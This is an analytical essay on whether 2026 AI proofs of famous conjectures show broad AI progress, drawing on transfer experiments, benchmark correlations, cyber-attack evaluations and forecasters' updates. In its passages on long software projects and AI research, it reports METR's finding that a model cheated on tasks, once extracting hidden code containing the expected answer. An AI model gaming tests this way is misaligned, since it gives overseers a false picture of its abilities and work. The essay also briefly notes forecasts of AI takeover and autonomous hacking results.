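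The October release is a better answer to complaints about human guidance and computing. As Dent reported, most of those results came from one prompt to one agent, so in those cases no team passed ideas between groups and no mathematician corrected the model as it worked. The average result also took a tiny fraction of the computing used in the Navier–Stokes effort.

These less famous results are stronger evidence of what a model can do by itself than the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. It would be hard to put the key idea into hundreds of prompts on unrelated subjects, because someone would first have to know hundreds of key ideas. Some doubts remain, because a single prompt can contain a decisive hint and people still chose the problems.

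## Whether skill in mathematics comes with other skills

Hundreds of proofs from single prompts are good evidence that a model can do research mathematics largely by itself. They provide little evidence about whether the model has also become better at running a project, advising a patient or designing an experiment. Transfer is improvement in one kind of task that comes with improvement in another. People who think the proofs show broad progress expect much more transfer than people who think they show skill only where answers can be checked.

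Skill in mathematics can come with other skills for two reasons. Training on mathematics may teach a model habits that help elsewhere, such as checking its own steps. Or a developer may train a model on mathematics and many other subjects at once, so that its skills in all of them improve together. Either way, a famous proof would be a sign of broad progress. But if the second explanation is right, a proof would stop being a reliable sign as soon as a developer put most of its effort into mathematics.

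### Models trained only on mathematics

The most direct test is to train a model on mathematics and nothing else, then see what happens to its other skills. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model that had completed only the first, general stage of training. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. Another copy learned to imitate worked solutions to the same problems by a larger model, a method called distillation. These are the average scores on four tests of each kind:

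| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 in the middle row, but its four individual scores average 51.0.

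Both copies of the model became much better at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation lost more than half its score on the simpler tasks. Huan and colleagues found the same difference when they tested more than 20 publicly available models. Those trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained by imitation often lost some. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, which changes the model less. Reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of connectives such as "but" and "so" the most, while imitation also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

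The gains outside mathematics look more general than they were because they came mostly from two tests. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a model's average percentage gain on other tests by its average percentage gain in mathematics. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, this gives about 80% for other reasoning and 29% for the simpler tasks. Most of the 80% comes from a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, and without that test the figure would be about 15%. Most of the 29% comes from a test of answering questions in conversation, and without it the figure would be about 5%.

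The original model scored very poorly on both of those tests, possibly because it had never learned to answer questions in the expected form. If so, part of the gain came from learning that form. The gains in coding, from 29.7 to 40.6, and on graduate-level science questions, from 42.6 to 57.7, are more convincing. The score for following instructions barely rose, from 69.2 to 70.0.

Newer experiments suggest that the result also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematical problems. Both got better at mathematics, but their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at everything.

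Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which training mostly changes how often a language model uses each of the strategies it already has. Suppose a language model uses strategy A 50% of the time on a planning task, B 30% and C 20%, and training on mathematics favours A and B. After enough training, it uses only those two, in the same ratio as before, so B's share rises to 30/80, or 37.5%. The language model has then improved at planning without practising it if B is the strategy that works, but it can no longer do the task if only C works.

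Across Qwen's answers to 240 questions, the average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after, as we would expect if training favours some strategies over others. However, 12.7% of the answers after training used an approach that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these approaches may have been new to the model, or just too rare to turn up in 16 tries.

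Other experiments with small models have also had mixed results. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), models trained on mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and programming. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation did, but produced limited gains outside mathematics.

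*When Domains Interact* (2026) found that skills transfer unevenly between subjects. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and tested it on the others. Its mathematics improved whichever subject it trained on, possibly because it had already seen so much mathematics in its general training. But its logic and puzzle-solving hardly improved unless it trained on logic or puzzles. If this holds for larger models, it is hard to infer broad progress from a proof, because a model would get better at mathematics after either broad or narrow training.

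These experiments count against both extreme positions. Training on mathematics can improve programming and science, so the comparison with Deep Blue is too pessimistic. But the gains are uneven and tend to be clearest on tasks with definite answers. The models tested were also far less advanced than the ones that proved famous conjectures. They had 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and worked on problems with short answers, and Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps. Nobody has published a similar experiment on a model capable of a long research proof, which might require planning and persistence that a contest problem does not.

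### The common factor in benchmark scores

Another approach is to compare many models and see whether those that are good at mathematics are also good at other things. Psychologists have done this with people for over a century. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology originally described how strongly abilities are correlated, not how many abilities someone has. Krakauer analysed the scores of 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 tests, as psychologists do with people, and found that models that scored high on one test strongly tended to score high on the rest.

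Epoch AI used rank correlations to measure whether models that rank high on one benchmark also rank high on others. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the same models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank in mathematics was therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

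Researchers can summarise such correlations with principal component analysis, which works roughly as follows:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Give every benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. Choose the weights so that this single number accounts for as much as possible of the variation in the table.
3. Remove what this number accounts for, and look for a second set of weights that does the same for the rest.

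In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component accounted for about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works much like an average and can reasonably be called general capability. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

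Most of the other half looked like noise. The possible exception was the second number, which was high for models that were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised these as Anthropic's models, hence the name "Claudiness". The pattern was only borderline significant. Other researchers have found one factor or three, and *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the changing set of models that people test.

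Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines several dozen benchmarks into one score for each model. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's general capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *C* goes up, the expected score goes up on every benchmark, though by different amounts. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

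A model with a spectacular result in mathematics may not be very capable in general. If we treat 0.68 as an ordinary correlation, a model two standard deviations above average in mathematics should be about 1.4 above average in another subject, but only if its developer trained it in the same way as the models that produced the correlation.

Among children aged 5 to 15, height and skill at arithmetic are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Teaching a child more arithmetic does not make the child taller. Language models' scores on different tests can likewise rise together because newer models use more computing power and better training data. Epoch AI warns that comparisons covering many years produce high correlations for this reason. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would put those two in the same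 order.

The Claudiness post describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds as long as developers kept working on everything. Testing a model that had received extra training in mathematics would show which world is the real one, because the training would raise its other scores only in the deep world.

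The post treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had lagged in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) still found this pattern in May, although the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Six months later, Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis. So a developer's relative weakness in mathematics can disappear quickly, but we can't tell from the scores whether Anthropic's models improved at everything or the company just trained them harder on mathematics.

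Correlations across past models are therefore a reasonable starting point for guessing what a new model can do, but they are weak evidence for deciding between the two views. They are least reliable for models that developers have optimised for proofs, which are the models people disagree about.

### What Astra could do besides mathematics

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders no longer have to guess. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a close relative of the model behind OpenAI's ten August results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, on about forty tests. Gains in percentage points can be misleading because a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve. The last column of this selection therefore gives the change in the odds, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100%:

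| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning recently found software flaws into working attacks | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6.3 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 1.6 |
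| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 1.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.1 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.0 |

Several of these numbers are not close to 1, which suggests that Astra improved at more than mathematics. But one general ability probably didn't drive all the gains, because we would then expect a clear rise in nearly every row. Some variation would be normal, since scores rise more steeply with capability on some benchmarks than on others. Still, that difference makes it hard to explain why the odds in mathematics rose more than eightfold while the life sciences gained almost nothing.

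The table roughly fits the view that AI improves fastest where answers can be checked. It is easy to check whether an attack on software worked, and the score for such attacks rose most, while the design and health scores barely changed. But software engineering is also fairly easy to check, and Astra hardly improved at it. OpenAI chose which tests to publish and designed several of them, so the selection may make Astra look better than it is.

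OpenAI also says that it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so some of the model's improvement at office work came from practicing office work, not from mathematics. This matters a lot for whether training on proofs will produce other abilities without further training, but not for whether a model that has produced a proof is likely to be good at other things.

The best evidence for broad progress comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore and work out both the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in May, and OpenAI lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9%.

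That score depended on how Astra kept track of the game. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Both scores are far higher than those of the models of May. With the second setup, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels, so it was not winning by exhaustive trial and error.

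These games may be closer to mathematics than they look. Astra did well partly by writing the rules in compact algebraic notation and then working out a plan, which is a fairly mathematical way to play. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It describes Astra as a "step-function change" but doesn't call it AGI. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that AI progress extends beyond mathematics and coding, but weaker evidence that it extends beyond tasks with a clear signal of success.

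Tests of hacking point the same way. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which it managed in 3 of 10 attempts, as the UK's AI Security Institute reported. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

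| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test network that, unlike earlier ones, had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find routes that its designers didn't know about. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in earlier tests. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended.

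Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a less one-sided improvement. On a test of finding unknown flaws in real systems, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and Sol solved 14%. On the hard challenges, Astra solved 39% and Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any in the most difficult category.

Hacking skill may be an example of transfer, though probably not from mathematics. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute considers this skill increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. But programming is much closer to hacking than number theory is, and it is clear whether a hack has succeeded.

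Anyone who predicted from the August proofs that a model would be better only at mathematics would have been wrong. This is the strongest argument here that solved problems show broad progress, but it is only one case, and outsiders had other clues in August. Around the time of the proofs, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, which was more direct evidence about hacking than any proof.

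### How Anthropic's models compare

Outsiders can't run the same comparison for the internal Anthropic model behind the 3SUM result, but they can test Claude Fable, which found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI's launch page includes scores for two versions of Fable and for Claude Opus 5:

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
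| AutomationBench | 17.4% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.4% | 52.6% | 30.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks at a command line) | 44.5% | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| DeepSWE | 69.9% | 67.4% | 73.7% |

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored the same in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 did far better at business workflows and scientific tasks. Opus 5 was clearly worse than Fable 5 at mathematics but better at everything else in the table. Ranking these models by their mathematics scores alone would have given the wrong order for most kinds of work.

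The figures come from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic but had no obvious reason to make one Claude model look better than another. A benchmark on which models already score 88% may also hide differences in their ability to do research. Even so, the comparison is a useful check on correlations that span many years, because skill in mathematics can be a poor guide to which model is better at other tasks when the models are from about the same time.

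### Long projects and finished products

Office work is a harder test for the broad view because a useful report or presentation has no single right answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) has two benchmarks of this kind, both of which use Elo ratings based on comparing models' work in pairs. On AA-Briefcase, a set of projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files, Astra rated about 90 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra would win about 63% of direct comparisons. But on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, Astra rated about 45 points below Sol and would win about 44%.

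Part of the drop may reflect less effort rather than less ability, since Astra averaged 24 turns per GDPval task and Sol averaged 45. On AA-Briefcase, Astra's analysis was better but its presentation was worse. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often it gives a false answer when it lacks the right one, fell from 92% to 51%. That is an improvement outside mathematics, but a model with a rate that high still needs careful supervision.

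Even the overall gain depends on which tests are included. Artificial Analysis reported on 9 September that Astra scored six points higher than Sol on its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's launch page shows a gap of only 0.3 points (61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol) on what is apparently an earlier version of the index.

Models that can settle famous conjectures still fail at a large share of ordinary tasks. Astra met every criterion on only 31% of its attempts at GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents. But this contrast exaggerates the unevenness, because researchers tend to abandon benchmarks that models have mastered and focus on those that remain difficult. The benchmarks still in use therefore overrepresent models' failures, as do the Erdős problems left on Bloom's list.

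Long software projects are easier to mark than reports, but a model can cheat on them. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. A mathematician can largely rule out this problem by using Lean, but a program can pass all its tests and still not do what its users need.

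Evidence from workplaces also shows that AI can increase activity more than finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

This result is weaker evidence of uneven ability than it seems, because a release also involves deciding what to build, reviewing the code and talking to users. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work of a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, so the number of releases rises by about 30%. The same numbers could therefore come from AI that is excellent at coding and does none of the other work. They don't show whether AI couldn't do that work or people didn't ask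 it to, and the answer may have changed since the programmers used those tools.

### AI research

AI research is the most important of these other skills for predicting the next few years. A model that could improve its successors might speed up progress in every other skill, including those that do not come with skill in mathematics. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. "Intern" is a sensible description of what the tests support, since an intern does work that someone else chooses and checks.

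AI research combines several tasks, some closer to mathematics than others. Working out a better algorithm is often a mathematical problem. Writing code and running small experiments resemble mathematics in that the results are quick to check, so both views predict progress there. Huan and colleagues' small model got better at programming after training only on mathematics, and Astra improved at data science and command-line work as well as at proofs. The disagreement therefore matters less for AI research than for medicine or management. Even someone who thinks that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer should expect it to take over much of a researcher's daily work.

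Skill at large engineering jobs is less certain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which models spend up to weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score in July was 56%. That score predates Astra and was already far beyond anything in the small training experiments, but someone would still have to find and repair the failures.

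The remaining work includes choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting ambiguous results. Mathematical proofs give little evidence of this kind of judgement, especially when people have chosen the problems. METR's experience with Sol raises another concern, because a model that finds ways to raise a score without doing the task could produce apparent improvements in AI that disappear when someone uses them to train a full-size model.

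How much these other skills matter depends on how much of AI research requires them. If AI makes half of the research ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even infinitely fast proofs and programs would raise that only to 2. If the unchanged part were a tenth of the work, the limit would be 10. The difference between these limits depends almost entirely on skills that a published proof does not test, and researchers have no established way to test them. ARC Prize lists how to measure whether AI can improve itself among the open questions for its next benchmarks.

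## What forecasters expected and how far they changed their minds

A result should change a forecast only if it is both unexpected and relevant. When an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, people who had expected it to happen that year learned little, while those who had thought it was decades away learned a lot about AI and mathematics. But they had reason to change a forecast about office work or economic growth only if they thought progress in mathematics made progress there more likely.

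### How surprising the results were

In early 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Two systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 16/8 = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky's view of AI progress. If no system had done so, the ratio would have been about 92/84, or 1.1, in favour of Christiano's. Because both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, the result was only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's.

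At the end of 2025, forecasters still expected the great open problems to remain unsolved for years or decades. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's probability forecasts, gave even odds that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by September 2031, the Riemann hypothesis by December 2059, and P versus NP by September 2072. A month later, traders in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a play-money market, gave AI a 13% chance of settling any of the 129 before 2027. AI settled at least two of them, the Jacobian conjecture in July and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

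The interviewer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* notes that people had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems. One solution in 25 years suggests a rate of about 4% a year, but that rate is a poor guide to what happens when a new kind of solver arrives.

The Riemann proof surprised even people who had followed the earlier results of 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus median was in the 2040s as recently as July and still 2035 just before the proof. Terence Tao suggested 2050 about a month before it. Williams quotes Tao explaining in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, who have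 excellent prediction records, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

That 10% was a higher estimate than it sounds, because the window was short. If the window was about three months and the chance stayed the same in every later three months, at least one more problem would more likely than not be solved within 20 months. That is much sooner than 2035, although this estimate covers several problems, not just Riemann.

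Claude did worse. When asked for the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". At a constant rate, 0.05% every 40 days would put the median date for a proof about 150 years away. A median of 2035 would imply about 0.9% every 40 days, or somewhat less at first if forecasters expected AI to keep improving. People seldom ask about such a short window unless they have heard some news, and Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering why someone would ask.

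Some of these dates make forecasters look worse than they were, because many people enter a forecast on Metaculus and don't return to update it. Mowshowitz therefore assumes that the real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. A smaller Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), asks when an AI will solve a Millennium problem by itself and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In July 2025 it had 16 forecasters and a median of July 2036. By June 2026, after the unit distance result, it had 17 forecasters and a median of December 2035, and the probability of success before 2030 had fallen from 27.8% to 26.5%. The forecasts probably changed so little because most of the forecasters hadn't looked at the question again.

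A few people came close. In a 2024 interview that circulated as *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, the founders of the mathematical AI company Harmonic, guessed that people and AI together might solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029. After OpenAI's August results, Alberto (2026), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, expected a successor to Astra to prove the hypothesis "next year". A commenter on Scott Aaronson's blog had bet another reader a penny that someone would resolve it by the end of 2027. When someone asked Aaronson at a dinner the night before the announcement whether a proof was still several years away, he replied that nobody should be sure any more, since AI had already proved a weaker version.

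These successful predictions are easier to find now than the bold ones that failed, so they don't show that the proof was predictable. AI progress also surprised forecasters outside mathematics. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

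### The same surprise with a close or a loose link

Bayes' theorem shows how surprise and relevance combine. Let G be the arrival of general AI before 2030, and let M be an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Then

new probability of G = old probability of G × (probability of M if G is true / overall probability of M)

Suppose that three forecasters all start with a 20% probability of G. These numbers are invented:

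| Forecaster | Chance of M if G is true | Chance of M if G is false | Overall chance of M | Probability of G after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, sees a close link | 6% | 1% | 2% | 60% |
| Surprised, sees a loose link | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2% | 24% |
| Expected the proof | 100% | 87.5% | 90% | 22% |

The proof surprises the first two forecasters equally, since both had given it a 2% chance. The first thinks the proof is six times as likely if general AI is close as if it is not, so that forecaster's probability of general AI triples. The second thinks the proof is about equally likely either way and raises the forecast by only four points. The third thinks general AI before 2030 would make the proof certain, but had expected the proof anyway and so can hardly raise the forecast. The overall probability of the proof therefore limits how far a forecast can rise, and how far it rises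 within that limit depends on how strongly the forecaster links the proof to general AI.

Forecasters seem to see some link between progress on mathematical benchmarks and the arrival of human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on the FrontierMath benchmark than people who expected it later. According to the post, this pattern wasn't inevitable, because someone can expect general AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks.

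Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* concerns the link more directly. The market's creator had until recently believed that an AI would need general intelligence to solve every problem that a team of Fields medallists could, and wrote that being wrong would be "another big update". In October 2025, traders put the chance at 19%. They might have thought that superhuman mathematics required general intelligence, or that it was unlikely before 2030 in any case, so the price alone can't measure the link.

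Past predictions give a small warning against assuming that progress in mathematics closely tracks general AI progress, since a forecast about mathematics came true on time while much broader ones did not. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions by September, and the Olympiad gold was the only success. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The sample is tiny, the predictions were chosen for being prominent, and those that come true late are graded as failures.

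### Who changed their forecasts of general AI

The broadest survey ended on 11 May, nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as an AI product that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. Because mathematics is only one of the many occupations in this definition, a forecaster could accept that AI had overtaken every mathematician and still expect AGI in the same year as before.

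The institute also asked panellists to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and compared their ratings with the same people's answers from mid-2025. Over those nine months, the average rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. These small changes came before almost all the results people now argue about.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts often enough to show what moved them. Its earlier updates concern an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November update concerns a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the equivalent for a company's whole research staff. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came first, followed by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026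 Timelines Update*, and then Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*:

| Update | Mathematical results since the last one | Change in forecast | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | No famous problem | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Progress in coding |
| 16 August | Unit distance, Jacobian, OpenAI's ten results | "Slightly shorter": medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for the three authors | Length of coding tasks, speed-up of programmers, company revenue |
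| 10 November | Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's October release | All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The August update came two weeks after what many mathematicians considered an astonishing month, but none of its three methods used a mathematical result. A podcast episode from the same month, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), also relied on general measures of AI progress, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's measurements of task length and data on AI companies.

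Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the single biggest source of the large change in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This was surprising, because less than three months earlier the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. The report was also directly relevant, because they were trying to predict when AI would take over AI research. Once they had an estimate of how much AI was already contributing, they had little need to infer anything from proofs. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Other evidence influenced them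 too, possibly including the October proofs but not the Riemann proof, which came ten days after they published.

Other people changed their forecasts for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who had given AI only an 8% chance of winning an Olympiad gold, now thought that AIs might be able to take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He complained that many of these people were making changes they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their internal work was going.

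These dates matter because readers could easily credit the Riemann proof with changes that came before it. Aaronson's post about the proof includes a conversation he had with his wife a couple of days earlier. He told her that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months.

Some people based their forecasts partly on mathematics. Häggström thinks AI may be able to start a cycle of self-improvement within months, and cites the year's mathematical results because he sees a close link between mathematics and AI research. Yudkowsky's warning-sign argument depends on a similar link. The forecaster Robert de Neufville reconsidered a narrower question, whether language models could forecast well. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he recalls doubting that they could, because they seemed bad at producing insights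 near the limits of human knowledge. He dropped that objection once they could solve important open problems. But he also had more direct evidence, because AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting tournament he was following.

Marcus did not change his forecast, although the proof should have surprised him more than most people. According to Häggström, in 2024 he had accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AGI has arrived, because otherwise Alpöge would not have needed to guide the work. The need for guidance is a good reason to think that AGI had not arrived in November, but a weaker reason to leave its expected date unchanged. A system that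 needs an expert's guidance this year may not need it next year, and most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Marcus can still keep the same date without contradiction if he thinks that mathematics and general intelligence are only loosely linked. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) took a position between Marcus and Häggström, writing that a threshold had "clearly been crossed" but that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

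### The jump in the market on P versus NP

Mathematical results changed forecasts about mathematics much more clearly. In the week of the Riemann proof, the price of a real-money bet that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. The odds had risen from 1:19 to better than even, so traders acted as if the week's news had a likelihood ratio of at least 19.

The Riemann proof was not the only news. Herbst (2026) notes in *167 Years, Then a Week* that Anthropic's proof for the warm-up problem, VP versus VNP, came out on 23 November.

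Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction. He considered the market's 16% chance of a verified solution in the last 37 days of 2026 too high. That figure was also oddly high next to the roughly 50% chance that traders gave a solution by the start of 2028, since a 16% chance every 37 days would compound to about 85% by then. Traders may have suspected that a company already had a proof, and expected that it would publish soon if it did. They may also have been betting hurriedly in a market that few people had noticed before that week.

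### Whether financial markets reacted

Investors have more money at stake than most forecasters do. Economists look for their expectations of explosive growth in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both push rates up. A standard simplified formula is

real interest rate = impatience + *k* × expected growth in consumption

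where *k* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If impatience is 1% and *k* is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 11%. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, used this argument to explain why the market seemed unmoved by Huang's announcement. The article appeared on the morning after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, too early to show what investors made of it. But they had already had more than a month to think about the August results.

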